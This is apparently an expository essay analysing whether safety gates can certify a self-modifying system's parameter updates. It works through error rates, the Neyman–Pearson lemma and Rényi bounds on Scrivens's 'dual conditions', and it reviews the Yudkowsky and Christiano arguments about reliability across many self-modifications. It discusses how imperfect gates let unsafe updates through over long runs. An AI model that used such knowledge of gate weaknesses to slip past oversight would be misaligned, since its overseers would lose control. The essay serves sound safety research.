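# Can Tests Certify That a Self-Modifying System's Parameter Updates Are Safe?

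## The problem of accepting or rejecting a system's own updates

A self-modifying system is a computer system that helps change how it will work later. In machine learning, these changes are usually to the system's parameters, the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how a neural network turns inputs into outputs. Some changes improve the system, many make little difference, and a few break something people depend on. If the system keeps proposing changes for as long as it runs, some check has to repeatedly separate the changes worth installing from the dangerous ones.

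For example, a small robot might drive across a cluttered room, steered by a neural network with a few hundred parameters. The network takes readings from distance sensors and outputs a speed and a steering angle. While the robot works, a training program searches for slightly different parameters that shorten the trip and proposes them as a replacement. Each proposed change is an update. The network with the new parameters is the candidate, and the network now steering the robot is the incumbent. A gate, which can be any rule, accepts or rejects the update before installation. If the gate accepts the update, the candidate becomes the incumbent and the next proposal starts from its parameters. If the gate rejects it, the incumbent stays and the training program tries again.

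A candidate is safe if the robot under its control never hits an obstacle in any layout the room allows. The search looks for short trips, and the shortest way round a table leg passes very close to it, so the search will keep turning up candidates that pass too close. Accepting an unsafe candidate also means that every later proposal starts from an unsafe network.

### Why nobody runs the full check every time

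Scrivens (2026), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Safety Verification for Self-Improving Systems*, describes this loop in general terms and adds a safety oracle, the procedure that determines whether a candidate is safe. Scrivens assumes that the oracle is resource-intensive, because it requires exhaustive simulation or a formal proof, and that the gate takes fewer resources to run. Without that assumption there would be no problem to study, because one could run the oracle on every update and install whatever passed.

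Computing time grows quickly, even with the modest numbers in this made-up example. Suppose six quantities describe each situation the robot can meet: its starting position (two numbers), its heading, the position of one movable obstacle (two more) and the obstacle's size. With a hundred values for each quantity, there are 100⁶, or a trillion, situations. At one millisecond per simulated trip, testing a single candidate in all of them takes about 32 years. Ten thousand processors would reduce that to a little over a day, but the training program may have a new proposal ready every few seconds. The grid also skips every layout between its points, and the simulator may be wrong about how the wheels grip the floor. The oracle is an idealisation that we agree to treat as the truth.

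A faster gate might simulate 1,000 random layouts, which takes one second, and accept the candidate if the robot hits nothing. A candidate that crashes in one of every thousand layouts would still have a 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 37%, chance of passing. The gate saves time by checking only some of the layouts, so it can accept a candidate that crashes in others.

### Two error rates and a base rate

Two numbers describe how good a gate is. The false acceptance rate, δ, is the probability that the gate accepts an update, given that the update is unsafe. The safe-acceptance rate is the probability that the gate accepts an update, given that the update is safe. Papers call the second number the true positive rate (TPR) because they count "safe" as the positive answer. Both numbers are necessary because a gate that rejects everything has a perfect δ of zero but also a TPR of zero, so the system never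 improves. Tightening a gate, for instance by requiring a robot to stay farther from every obstacle, usually lowers both rates.

Neither rate depends on the share of proposals that are unsafe. The training program and the room determine this share, called the base rate π, so a better gate does not change it.

It is easy to misread δ as the chance that an accepted update is unsafe. That chance is a different quantity, which follows from Bayes' rule:

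P(unsafe | accepted) = πδ / (πδ + (1 − π)·TPR)

Suppose a gate accepts 1% of unsafe updates (δ) and 30% of safe ones (TPR). If nine in ten proposals are unsafe, about 23% of the updates it accepts are unsafe. If only one in ten is unsafe, the same gate's figure is below 0.4%. Knowing that a gate "lets through 1% of bad updates" is therefore not enough to judge the network that ends up controlling the robot, because the result also depends on how many proposals are unsafe and how many safe ones the gate accepts.

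### What happens over many proposals

Suppose that each unsafe proposal passes with probability δ, independently of the others. The chance that none of N unsafe proposals passes is then (1 − δ)^N. For small δ this is close to e^(−δN), so it depends mainly on the product of the error rate and the number of unsafe proposals.

| False acceptance rate δ | None passes in 100 unsafe proposals | None in 500 | None in 10,000 |
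|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 37% | 0.7% | practically 0 |
| 0.1% | 90% | 61% | 0.005% |
| 0.01% | 99% | 95% | 37% |

An error rate of 1% would be respectable for many one-off tests, but after 500 unsafe proposals it leaves less than one chance in a hundred that none has passed. By the same formula, the error rate δ has to be about one in ten thousand for a 95% chance that nothing unsafe passes in 500 attempts. For a billion attempts it has to be about one in twenty billion, and no realistic number of test drives could establish that.

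These calculations count only unsafe proposals, so covering all proposals requires the base rate. At step n, the probability that a proposal is unsafe and passes is πₙδₙ, where πₙ is the base rate and δₙ is the false acceptance rate at that step. The expected number of unsafe acceptances over a run is the sum of these products. With 1,000 proposals, a base rate of 50% and δ = 1%, the expected number is five. With a base rate of 2%, it is 0.2, and the chance of accepting no unsafe proposal rises to about 82%. Scrivens sums the false acceptance rates without the base rate in the first of two "dual conditions", which require bounded total risk and unbounded total improvement. Omitting the base rate is cautious because π can never exceed one.

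The expected number of unsafe acceptances does not depend on whether the gate's errors are independent, but the chance of a clean record depends on it a great deal. Suppose the gate's only weakness is a possible fault in its simulator, which has a 1% chance of existing and would let every unsafe candidate through. Over 500 unsafe proposals, the expected number of unsafe acceptances is still five, but there is a 99% chance that none passes and a 1% chance that all 500 do. The risk arises once, in the simulator, and does not grow with each new proposal. Much of the older argument about self-modification depends on whether risk arises once like this or accumulates with each proposal.

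### Where the demand for reliability at every step comes from

The argument comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. They worried about whether an AI would keep its goals as it rewrote its own code many times and became more capable.

An early version of this problem appears in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (Yudkowsky, 2004), which lists preserving a fixed property through self-modification among the problems that a designer of safe AI has to solve. Yudkowsky contrasted "deductive (probability ∼100%)" self-improvement, which preserves such a property, with probabilistic self-modification that preserves no fixed goal, such as directed evolution. He listed both as ways to cause a disaster. Deductive self-improvement is included because the designers might preserve the wrong property, so he did not consider reliability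 from step to step sufficient for safety.

Two years later, Yudkowsky (2006) used chip design as a model for the idea in a draft chapter that Oxford University Press published as *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008). Engineers who design a chip with 155 million transistors cannot send out a patch, so they prove the design correct. A person chooses the intermediate results, a theorem-proving program fills in the formal steps between them, and a simple program checks each step. A formal proof does not become less trustworthy as it gets longer. Yudkowsky suggested that an AI that could both invent large designs and "verify its steps with extreme reliability" might keep its goals stable through many self-modifications. He also pointed to related work by Jürgen Schmidhuber, whose Gödel machine would rewrite itself only after proving that the rewrite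 was worthwhile.

The clearest statement is in Yudkowsky (2013), *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, which introduces a draft paper on "tiling" agents, meaning agents that approve the construction of successors very like themselves. Yudkowsky wrote that the overall risk of a catastrophe should contain no sizeable "conditionally independent component" that arises anew each time the system changes itself, like the fresh 1% at every step described above. A proof meets this demand because the millionth proved step is as good as the first if the axioms are true, and any error in the axioms was there from the beginning, as with the faulty simulator. An average score on a set of test problems gives no such protection, and Yudkowsky concluded that such tests were unsuitable for changes that could fail catastrophically, such as changes to the code that represents the system's goals.

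Yudkowsky limited his claim in ways that later retellings could easily omit. He proposed something like proof for certain kinds of self-modification at some stages of development, partly because early self-modification happens inside a computer chip, which is a highly deterministic environment. A robot is a harder case. One can prove what its network will compute, but whether it hits a table leg also depends on the floor, the sensors and whether someone has moved the table. Yudkowsky said the paper's content was very far from how a realistic AI would work, and the problem remained open for agents that reason with probabilities. MIRI continued this line of research, and its *New report* (2015) announced work by Benja Fallenstein and Nate Soares on how an agent could reason reliably about its own future versions.

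Paul Christiano, who had helped refine the tiling paper at a MIRI workshop in November 2012, argued in an undated essay, *Stable self-improvement as an AI safety problem*, that talk of "billions" of changes was misleading. Ten successive improvements of 30% multiply efficiency more than thirteenfold, and by then the system can redo the earlier design work far better than its makers did, so the relevant count is perhaps in the tens. He added that failures of related changes are highly correlated, that ordinary testing can give fairly high confidence, and that an old version can monitor its successor's operation. He also thought the system need not install every small gain at once, since waiting until the gains amount to 30% reduces its speed by less than a quarter.

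Christiano is right about correlation, and the table above is too pessimistic wherever errors share a cause. His count is more doubtful, because it includes only the improvements that someone installs, whereas a gate has to accept or reject every proposal. Suppose that finding ten good updates takes 1,000 proposals and that half of those are unsafe. With δ = 1% and one decision per proposal, the gate receives 500 unsafe proposals and would be expected to pass five of them, regardless of how few improvements the system needed.

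Batching helps mainly by letting the tester put the effort of a hundred tests into one decision, which should lower δ. If each of 100 small changes has an independent 1% chance of being unsafe, and one unsafe change makes the whole batch unsafe, the batch has a 63% chance of being unsafe. Without a reduction in δ, one decision on the batch therefore carries almost two thirds of the expected risk of a hundred separate decisions, and rejecting the batch also discards its good changes. In any case, Christiano was writing about a machine that reasons as well as a person and shares its makers' values. A controller with a few hundred parameters has no such judgement, so its safety depends entirely on the gate.

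### Present systems and three kinds of gate

Such loops now exist in practice, although many of them don't change the model's parameters. *Self-Evolving Agent Harness* (Wei, Guan and colleagues, 2026) reviews AI agents that revise their own prompts, memory, tools and control code around a language model whose weights stay fixed. If no revision passes, the current version stays in place. Scrivens tested a gate for parameter updates on GPT-2, a language model with 124 million parameters. The updates were confined to an add-on of 147,456 trainable numbers.

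The gates people have proposed for such loops differ mainly in their input. A classifier's input is the update. For the robot, one would take past updates that the oracle has already labelled safe or unsafe, reduce each to a handful of measurements of its parameters, and train the classifier to predict the label. The classifier can then label a new candidate in a fraction of a second, without driving the robot.

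A statistical test instead measures the candidate's behaviour. The tester runs the candidate in newly sampled layouts and accepts it only if the results are too good to attribute to chance. Wei and colleagues derive such a rule for software revisions. The candidate and the current version attempt the same new tasks, and the candidate replaces the current version only if it performs better by more than a margin that allows for chance. This margin grows with the number of comparisons over the whole run. However, the rule compares average performance, so it can accept a candidate that does better on average but still causes a rare collision.

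The remaining option is to prove, from a mathematical description of the robot and the room, that no permitted layout leads to a collision, and to reject the candidate if no proof is found. Scrivens calls such a gate sound when every update it accepts is safe, which makes δ zero by definition. However, the gate also rejects safe candidates for which it finds no proof, and the reliability of the zero depends on how accurately the description matches the robot and the room.

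Scrivens's main claim is that the choice of gate determines whether a system can keep its total risk finite and still accept improvements forever. Under stated assumptions about how safe and unsafe updates resemble each other and how fast the permitted error rate shrinks, a classifier cannot do both, while a gate that relies on proofs can. It is less obvious whether a test on fresh behaviour can, because the tester can always get more evidence by running the candidate for longer.

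## The best possible test for a single update

A gate accepts or rejects an update based on limited input, such as a few measurements of the new parameters or the results of some test drives. Some values of that input are more common among safe updates and others among unsafe ones. If we knew exactly how common each value is in each group, we could work out the best possible gate for that input. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson solved this problem for statistical tests in general in 1933. Their result, the Neyman–Pearson lemma, gives the highest safe-acceptance rate (TPR) that any gate using that input, including classifiers not yet invented, can reach at a given false acceptance rate (δ).

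### The Neyman–Pearson lemma

Suppose the robot's gate receives only the size of each parameter update, sorted into one of four classes. The percentages in this example are made up.

| Size of change | Share of safe updates | Share of unsafe updates | Likelihood ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 40% | 5% | 8 |
| Small | 30% | 15% | 2 |
| Medium | 20% | 30% | 0.67 |
| Large | 10% | 50% | 0.2 |

The likelihood ratio is the share of safe updates with a given observation, divided by the share of unsafe updates with that observation. Accepting a whole class adds its share of the unsafe updates to δ and its share of the safe updates to the TPR. The best gate therefore accepts classes in order of likelihood ratio, highest first, until δ reaches its limit. If the limit is 5%, the best gate accepts all the tiny changes and nothing else, for a TPR of 40%. Accepting a random third of the small changes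 instead would also use up the 5%, but would let in only 10% of the safe updates. If the limit rises to 10%, the best gate accepts all the tiny changes and a random third of the small ones, for a TPR of 50%.

In general, let x be the gate's input, s(x) the probability (or probability density) of x among safe updates, and u(x) the same among unsafe ones. The likelihood ratio is s(x)/u(x). By the lemma, the best gate accepts when this ratio exceeds a threshold t, rejects when it falls below t, and can accept with a set probability when it equals t. The limit on δ determines t.

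The proof is short. Let a\*(x) be the probability that this gate accepts on input x, which is 1 above the threshold and 0 below it. Let a(x) be the acceptance probability of any rival gate whose false acceptance rate is no higher. Then, for every x,

(a\*(x) − a(x)) · (s(x) − t·u(x)) ≥ 0

Above the threshold, the second bracket is positive and the first cannot be negative, because a\*(x) is 1. Below the threshold, the second bracket is negative and the first cannot be positive, because a\*(x) is 0. Adding up over all values of x turns the terms with s into safe-acceptance rates and the terms with u into false acceptance rates:

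(TPR\* − TPR) ≥ t · (δ\* − δ)

The rival's δ is at most δ\*, so the right-hand side is zero or more, and the rival's TPR cannot exceed TPR\*.

Lowering t traces a curve of the best TPR for each δ, called the receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve. In the example, the curve starts at zero for both rates and passes through a TPR of 40% at δ = 5%, 70% at 20% and 90% at 50%, before both rates reach 100%. The slope of each stretch is the likelihood ratio of the class the gate starts to accept there, so each stretch adds less TPR per percentage point of δ than the one before. No gate with the same input can be above this curve, but a badly trained one can be far below it.

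Many classifiers output an estimated probability that an update is safe. By Bayes' rule, the true probability rises with the likelihood ratio, so a cutoff on one is equivalent to a cutoff on the other. A different base rate changes all the probabilities but not their order. The order also matters for a gate that may refer doubtful cases to the safety oracle. *Neyman-Pearson Classification with Indecisions* (2026) proves that, for any classifier that may leave some cases undecided, there is a rule that does at least as well by assigning one class at the top of the ordering and the other at the bottom, and leaving the cases in between undecided.

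### Two bell curves

The trade-off has a simple form when the input is a single number that follows a bell curve for both safe and unsafe updates. If the unsafe updates have an average of 0 and the safe ones an average of Δ, both with a standard deviation of 1, then Δ is the separation, or the distance between the two averages in standard deviations.

The likelihood ratio is then e^(Δx − Δ²/2), which rises with x, so the best gate accepts every update whose measurement exceeds some cutoff c. Write Φ(z) for the probability that a bell curve with average 0 and standard deviation 1 gives a value below z, and Φ⁻¹ for the reverse operation, which turns a probability back into a value. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.01) is −2.33, because 1% of such a curve is more than 2.33 standard deviations below the average. An unsafe update exceeds the cutoff with probability δ = Φ(−c), so c = −Φ⁻¹(δ). A safe update has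 an average higher by Δ and exceeds the same cutoff with probability Φ(Δ − c). Putting the two together gives

TPR = Φ(Φ⁻¹(δ) + Δ)

With δ = 1% and Δ = 1, the cutoff is 2.33, which is 1.33 standard deviations above the average safe update. Only 9.2% of safe updates exceed it.

| Separation Δ | Best TPR at δ = 1% | Best TPR at δ = 0.1% | Best TPR at δ = 0.01% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 1.3% | 0.13% | 0.014% |
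| 1 | 9.2% | 1.8% | 0.33% |
| 2 | 37% | 14% | 4.3% |

The smallest separation here is close to the highest of the three that *Empirical Validation of the Classification–Verification Dichotomy for AI Safety Gates* (Scrivens, 2026) measured on simulated robots. At that separation, the gate is hardly better than random selection, which would accept 1% of both groups. Cutting δ tenfold there also cuts the TPR almost tenfold, while at Δ = 2 the same cut reduces the TPR by a factor of 2.7. A stricter gate therefore reduces the TPR proportionally much less when the two groups are far apart. To accept 90% of safe updates at δ = 0.01%, roughly the error rate needed for 500 unsafe proposals, a gate would need a separation of 5.

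More measurements can increase the separation. If they are independent and have the same spread in both groups, the squares of their separations add, so 25 measurements with a separation of 0.2 each give a combined separation of 1. Measurements that largely repeat one another add much less. An extra measurement can never make the best gate worse, because the gate doesn't have to use it.

The formula assumes that safe and unsafe updates have equal spreads, and when they don't, the separation can be badly misleading. Suppose unsafe updates are larger changes in every direction, so that ten independent measurements average 0 in both groups but have a standard deviation of 1 among safe updates and 3 among unsafe ones. Because the averages are equal, Δ is zero and the formula gives a TPR of 1% at δ = 1%. But the best gate, which accepts an update when the squares of its ten measurements add up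 to less than about 23, reaches a TPR of 99% at the same δ. Scrivens also defines separation as a distance between averages, so a small measured value does not by itself prove that every gate must be weak.

The lemma also assumes that we know both distributions, but in practice someone has to estimate them from labelled examples. If an engineer sets the cutoff so that exactly 10 of 1,000 known unsafe updates pass, the true δ will be above 1% about half the time by chance. δ tends to be even higher if the engineer used the same 1,000 examples to fit the classifier, because the classifier then suits those examples better than new ones. *Tightening Control in Neyman–Pearson Linear Classification* (2026) connects a learned classifier's failure to keep to its error limit with overly optimistic estimates of its performance. Older methods have guarantees that hold for any sample size, but according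 to the paper, their bounds are often too conservative to be of much practical use. A learned gate therefore has to give up some TPR as a safety margin, so the figures in the table are upper limits.

### How many accepted updates are unsafe

The earlier formula for the unsafe share of accepted updates, which came from Bayes' rule, is easier to use here in terms of odds. Among accepted updates,

unsafe : safe = (π / (1 − π)) · (δ / TPR)

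The first factor is the odds before the gate, and the second is the gate's contribution. A robot that Scrivens simulated provides a realistic high base rate. Its controller has 240 parameters and steers it around three circular obstacles. When Scrivens added random noise to the parameters of a safe controller, only about 19% of the resulting controllers were safe, so π was about 81%. The next table combines this base rate, and a much lower one of 10%, with the best gates for two bell curves.

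| Separation Δ | Unsafe share of accepted updates, π = 81%, δ = 1% | Same, π = 81%, δ = 0.1% | Same, π = 10%, δ = 1% | Same, π = 10%, δ = 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.09 | 77% | 76% | 8.1% | 7.6% |
| 1 | 32% | 19% | 1.2% | 0.6% |
| 2 | 10% | 3% | 0.3% | 0.08% |

With a separation of 0.09, the gate rejects nearly every proposed update, yet 77% of the updates it accepts are unsafe, compared with 81% of all those proposed. Making the gate ten times stricter barely helps. The engineer would do better to reduce the proportion of proposed updates that are unsafe, for instance by proposing smaller changes, than to adjust the cutoff.

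With a separation of 1, a stricter gate improves the accepted updates but slows the system down. At the high base rate, the training program needs about 57 proposals for each safe update the gate accepts when δ = 1%, and about 290 when δ = 0.1%.

### Where overlap comes from

In the table of four sizes, every class contains some unsafe updates, so a gate that must never accept an unsafe update has to reject all four classes, and its TPR is zero. The general condition is called overlap, and it means that if safe updates produce a set of observations with positive probability, unsafe updates do too. Under overlap, a gate that accepts unsafe updates with probability zero also accepts safe updates with probability zero.

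Overlap makes a perfect gate impossible, but a gate can still be extremely good in practice if the overlap is small enough. Two bell curves overlap at any finite distance, yet at a separation of 10, the best gate could have a δ of one in a billion and still accept more than 99.99% of safe updates.

It usually arises because the gate's input is a summary of the parameters. For some of the gates, Scrivens reduced the robot's 240 parameters to 13 numbers: the overall sizes of three weight matrices and of the bias vector; the spectral radius, which measures the strength of the network's internal feedback; and the average, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the time constants and of all the parameters together. Swapping the two rows of a safe controller's output matrix sends each control signal to the wrong channel, so the robot pushes in the wrong direction, but all 13 numbers stay the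 same. A gate that relies only on those numbers can't distinguish the two controllers, however many examples it learns from.

A swap like this is much larger than the random changes in Scrivens's experiment, but the same problem exists on a small scale. The summary has 13 numbers and the system has 240 parameters, so from a typical starting point the parameters can move slightly in about 227 independent directions without changing the summary. If some of those movements determine whether the system hits an obstacle, safe and unsafe updates share the same summary.

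Overlap can also arise when safety depends on something other than the parameters. For example, a safe controller may become unsafe, with no change to its parameters, because somebody moved a table. Scrivens's simulations exclude this source of overlap because the oracle uses fixed random seeds and always returns the same result for the same controller.

### With all the parameters, a perfect test exists

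Scrivens defines the safety oracle as a function that labels every full parameter vector either safe or unsafe, which has an awkward consequence for the theory. No vector has both labels, so a gate that accepts exactly the safe vectors has δ = 0 and a TPR of 1. Overlap is therefore impossible in the full parameter space as long as any safe updates occur.

The Neyman–Pearson lemma still holds here but doesn't help. The likelihood ratio is infinite for every safe update and zero for every unsafe one, so computing it is the same problem the oracle solves. We know that the perfect gate exists, but not how to compute it efficiently. Similarly, a number's digits determine whether it is prime. Someone who knows only that the last digit is 7 cannot tell, since 17 is prime and 27 is not, but that uncertainty comes from the missing digits.

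Scrivens partly acknowledges this by listing perfectly separable distributions among the cases that the impossibility result does not cover, along with discrete parameters and updates restricted in advance so that overlap cannot occur. The first exception is broader than it looks, because a deterministic oracle makes the distributions perfectly separable for every gate that receives all the parameters. The exception for discrete parameters is also broad. A digital computer stores each parameter with a finite number of bits, so strictly speaking this exception covers every network that runs on one, although there are far too many possible settings for anyone to label them all.

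The proof-based gate in the same paper also conflicts with overlap in the full space. That gate accepts an update if the new parameters are within a calculated distance of a controller already known to be safe. Its only input is the parameter vector, and the paper includes a proof that it has δ = 0 while accepting some safe updates. Under overlap, no classifier or verifier with that input could do this. The impossibility theorem and the proof-based gate can both be correct only if the theorem's classifiers receive less information than the gate.

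Some of the classifiers received all 240 parameters, and Scrivens attributes their failure to overlap too. Overlap cannot occur for these classifiers, so they must have failed for another reason, such as too few examples or a poor learning method.

### How Scrivens defends the assumption

Scrivens argues that the distributions of safe and unsafe updates overlap because the updates arise from random noise. The noise follows a bell curve, so it has full support, meaning that it can reach every region of the parameter space with positive probability. If a smooth boundary between safe and unsafe parameters passes through this space, updates will fall on both sides of it.

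The first part of the argument is sound. It shows that both safe and unsafe updates occur, and that some safe updates are extremely close to unsafe ones, so a gate that measures parameters imprecisely will make mistakes near the boundary. But it does not show that the distributions of safe and unsafe updates overlap. Suppose the system has a single parameter, updates change it by an amount x drawn from a standard bell curve, and an update is unsafe whenever x is above 1. The noise has full support, the boundary is smooth, and about 16% of updates are unsafe, yet a gate that rejects exactly the updates with x above 1 makes no mistakes.

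Adding a second parameter shows what the argument depends on. Let the two changes, x and y, be independent draws from standard bell curves, and let the gate receive only x. If an update is safe when x is below 1, safe and unsafe updates still have no values of x in common. If it is safe when y is below 1, x is useless and no gate can do better than accepting updates at random. If it is safe when x + y is below 1, every value of x can belong to a safe or an unsafe update, but x is still informative. The probability that an update is safe is 99.9% at x = −2, 84% at x = 0 and 16% at x = 2. The updates have the same distribution in all three cases, and the boundary is always a straight line. The cases differ in whether updates with the same x can be on opposite sides of that line. For a real summary, such as Scrivens's 13 numbers, someone has to show that this happens for practically every summary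 value that a safe update can produce. It seems likely for those 13, but it depends on the summary, so it has to be checked again for each new one.

A gate that sees the full parameter vector can still face overlap in one sense, because the designer may not know exactly where the boundary between safe and unsafe controllers lies. A designer who has labelled a few thousand controllers might give a new one a 70% chance of being safe. The lemma also applies to such probabilities. Accepting the updates most likely to be safe first gives the highest expected number of safe acceptances for a given expected number of unsafe ones. But this overlap shrinks whenever the designer labels more controllers or proves something about the boundary, so it does not set a permanent limit. The gate's errors are also likely to be related, because a wrong belief about one part of the boundary affects every update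 in that region.

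## How false acceptances add up over many updates

If δ stays fixed and unsafe proposals keep coming, the expected number of unsafe acceptances grows without limit. To keep that number finite, the gate has to become stricter over time, which also makes it reject more safe updates. The dual conditions describe a gate that keeps its total risk finite and never stops accepting safe updates. If δₙ and TPRₙ are the two rates at step n, and the sums run over all steps to infinity, the conditions are

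Σ δₙ < ∞ and Σ TPRₙ = ∞

### What the conditions guarantee

The first sum is the risk budget B. It equals the expected number of unsafe acceptances when every proposal is unsafe, and exceeds it otherwise. If B is finite, the Borel–Cantelli lemma, a standard result in probability theory, implies that with probability one the system accepts only finitely many unsafe updates, though it may still accept some. When defining the conditions, Scrivens writes that a finite sum makes the system "almost surely safe" over infinitely many steps, which means safe with probability one. But the supporting formula, that the product of all the factors (1 − δₙ) is above zero, shows only that the system has some chance of never accepting an unsafe update. In the companion paper on experiments, Scrivens correctly calls this a "strictly positive probability".

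If the gate's errors are independent and the error budget B is spread thinly over many steps, the chance of accepting no unsafe updates is about e^(−B) when every proposal is unsafe. That chance is 37% with B = 1, and raising it to 95% requires a B of about 0.05. The smaller budget is also enough if the errors are not independent, because the chance of at least one unsafe acceptance is at most the expected number of unsafe acceptances. With B = 1, this upper bound is 100%, so it gives no guarantee.

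The second condition rules out a gate that meets the first by rejecting every update. If Σ TPRₙ is finite, the system accepts only finitely many safe updates and then stops changing. Scrivens calls this sum "utility," but it counts safe acceptances, not how much each one improves the system. A robot that accepts a million harmless changes has high utility even if none of them shortens its trip.

### From one test to an infinite run

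Scrivens's Theorem 1 covers error rates that fall at least as fast as a power law, δₙ ≤ c/n^p, with p above 1. The sum of such rates is finite, so the first condition holds. By the theorem, the second condition must then fail, provided that the gate's input does not separate safe and unsafe updates too well.

The proof again uses the likelihood ratio r = s(x)/u(x) and the gate's acceptance probability a(x). Let E stand for an average over unsafe updates. Then δ = E[a]. Multiplying by r turns an average over unsafe updates into one over safe updates, so TPR = E[r·a]. Hölder's inequality limits the average of a product. For any number α above 1,

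E[r·a] ≤ (E[r^α])^(1/α) · (E[a^(α/(α−1))])^((α−1)/α)

Since a is between 0 and 1, raising it to a power above 1 cannot make it larger, and the average in the last bracket is at most δ. Writing β for (α − 1)/α and C for the first factor gives

TPR ≤ C·δ^β

C depends on the two distributions but not on the gate. It is usually expressed through the Rényi divergence of order α, which measures how far one distribution is from another. van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, give a definition that here becomes D_α = ln(E[r^α])/(α − 1), so C = e^(β·D_α). They also show that D_α never decreases as α rises. Raising α therefore usually increases C, but it also increases the exponent β, which helps when δ is small.

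In the earlier example with four sizes of parameter change, r² averages 3.95 among unsafe updates. With α = 2, this gives TPR ≤ 1.99·√δ. At δ = 5% the bound is 44%, close to the 40% that the best gate reaches. At δ = 1% the bound is 20%, but the best gate reaches only 8%.

The last step sums the bound over the run. If δₙ = c/n^p, the safe-acceptance rates sum to at most C·c^β times the sum of 1/n^(pβ), which is finite when pβ > 1, or equivalently when the order α > p/(p − 1). For p = 2, order 3 is high enough, because β is then 2/3 and pβ is 4/3. For p = 1.1, the order must be above 11. For two normal distributions with equal spread, the Rényi divergence is αΔ²/2, which is finite at every order. In that case, a suitable order exists for every p above 1, so the expected total number of safe acceptances is finite.

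Scrivens's Theorem 4 reaches the same conclusion by counting the steps at which the best gate would accept a given safe update. If U is the share of unsafe updates with a higher likelihood ratio than this one, the gate accepts it at step n when U is below δₙ = c/n^p, which holds only for steps up to (c/U)^(1/p). Averaging this count over all safe updates gives an upper limit on Σ TPRₙ. For Δ = 1 and p = 2, Scrivens reports a limit of 1.76, compared with 2.03 from Hölder's inequality. These figures match a false acceptance rate that starts at 10% and falls as 1/n², so such a gate would on average accept fewer than two safe updates in an infinite run.

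### Where a power law permits endless improvement

The requirement α > p/(p − 1) excludes some simple cases, such as the earlier example of overlap, in which x and y are independent bell-curve changes, an update is safe when x + y is below 1, and the gate receives only x. The best gate accepts updates with x below some very low threshold, −t. An accepted update is unsafe only if y is above 1 + t, so an unsafe acceptance requires two independent rare events, while a safe acceptance requires only one. As the gate becomes stricter, δ therefore shrinks roughly like the square of the TPR, or faster.

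At δ = 10⁻⁶, the best TPR is 0.54%, which is above √δ = 0.1%. If δₙ = 0.6/n², B is about 1 and TPRₙ stays above 0.78/n. The sum of 1/n is infinite, so this gate meets both dual conditions under a power law with p = 2. If y counts only half as much towards safety, the gate meets them for powers up to 5.

This example contradicts Theorem 4 as stated. The theorem requires only that the Rényi divergence be finite at some order above 1, which the example satisfies because its divergence is finite only below order 2. Theorem 4 therefore needs the same stricter requirement as Theorem 1, which for p = 2 is a finite divergence at an order above 2. The example does not meet that requirement, so it does not contradict Theorem 1.

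The example also weakens the case for applying Theorem 1 to real updates. Scrivens argues that bell-curve noise and a piecewise smooth safety boundary make the divergence finite for orders near 1. If it were finite only up to order 1.1, the theorem would cover only error rates that fall faster than 1/n¹¹. To apply the theorem to a particular set of measurements, one has to show that the divergence is finite at a high enough order, and a small distance between the averages is not enough to show this.

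### The most a gate can accept in N steps

No real system runs forever, and Theorem 5 gives a limit for a run of N steps. It relies on the ROC curve, which shows the best TPR for each δ, being concave. This means that each further percentage point of δ adds no more TPR than the one before.

For a concave curve, the average of the TPRs at N steps cannot exceed the TPR at the average δ, which is B/N. Multiplying by N gives the ceiling

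Σ TPRₙ ≤ N·TPR(B/N)

The best gate reaches this ceiling by using the same error rate, B/N, at every step. If B = 1 and the two distributions are bell curves with Δ = 1, the ceiling is 9.2 safe acceptances in 100 steps, 32.7 in 10,000 and 87.2 in a million. Between 10,000 steps and a million, the number of proposals grows by a factor of 100, but the ceiling grows by a factor of only 2.7. The ceiling for bell curves never stops growing, but it eventually grows more slowly than any positive power of N.

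The ceiling on safe acceptances rises steeply with the separation Δ. For 500 steps and B = 1, Scrivens gives ceilings of 4.3 at Δ = 0.5, 15.1 at Δ = 1 and 95 at Δ = 2. At Δ = 0.09, near the highest separation measured on the simulated robots, the same formula gives a ceiling of fewer than two safe acceptances in a million steps.

Scrivens calls the ceiling universal, and the formula N·TPR(B/N) does hold for any two distributions, because the trade-off curve always has the required shape. *Gaussian Differential Privacy* (2019) proves this in terms of the two error rates of a statistical test. The numbers and the slow growth, however, hold for bell curves and not for every pair of distributions. In the example with x and y, the ceiling for a million steps and B = 1 is about 5,400, and it grows faster than √N. The averages of x for safe and unsafe updates are about 1.4 standard deviations apart,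 and two bell curves with that separation would have a ceiling below 500.

When the distributions overlap, the best TPR always approaches zero as δ does, so the ceiling grows more slowly than the number of steps. The gate therefore accepts a smaller share of the safe updates in longer runs. Whether that matters depends on how much each accepted update achieves. Christiano estimates that a system might need only tens of large improvements, which would fit under a ceiling of 87. A training program that improves the robot through hundreds of thousands of tiny steps would still be far from finished at that ceiling.

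### A slower schedule meets both conditions

Some error rates have a finite sum even though they fall more slowly than any power law with p above 1. Scrivens's example is δₙ = 1/(n ln² n), whose sum is finite because the integral of 1/(x ln² x) from 2 to infinity is 1/ln 2. At n = 2, the formula gives slightly more than 1, which is not a valid probability. Replacing n with n + 1 and multiplying by 0.474 keeps every rate below 1 and makes B equal to 1.

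Let z be the gate's cutoff at step n, so that δₙ = Φ(−z). For bell curves, every accepted update has a likelihood ratio of at least e^(Δz − Δ²/2), so

TPRₙ ≥ δₙ · e^(Δz − Δ²/2)

As δₙ shrinks, z grows roughly like √(2 ln n). The factor e^(Δ√(2 ln n)) eventually outgrows any power of ln n, including the ln² n in the denominator of δₙ, so TPRₙ eventually exceeds 1/n and Σ TPRₙ is infinite. The best test for two bell curves therefore meets both dual conditions whenever their separation Δ is above zero.

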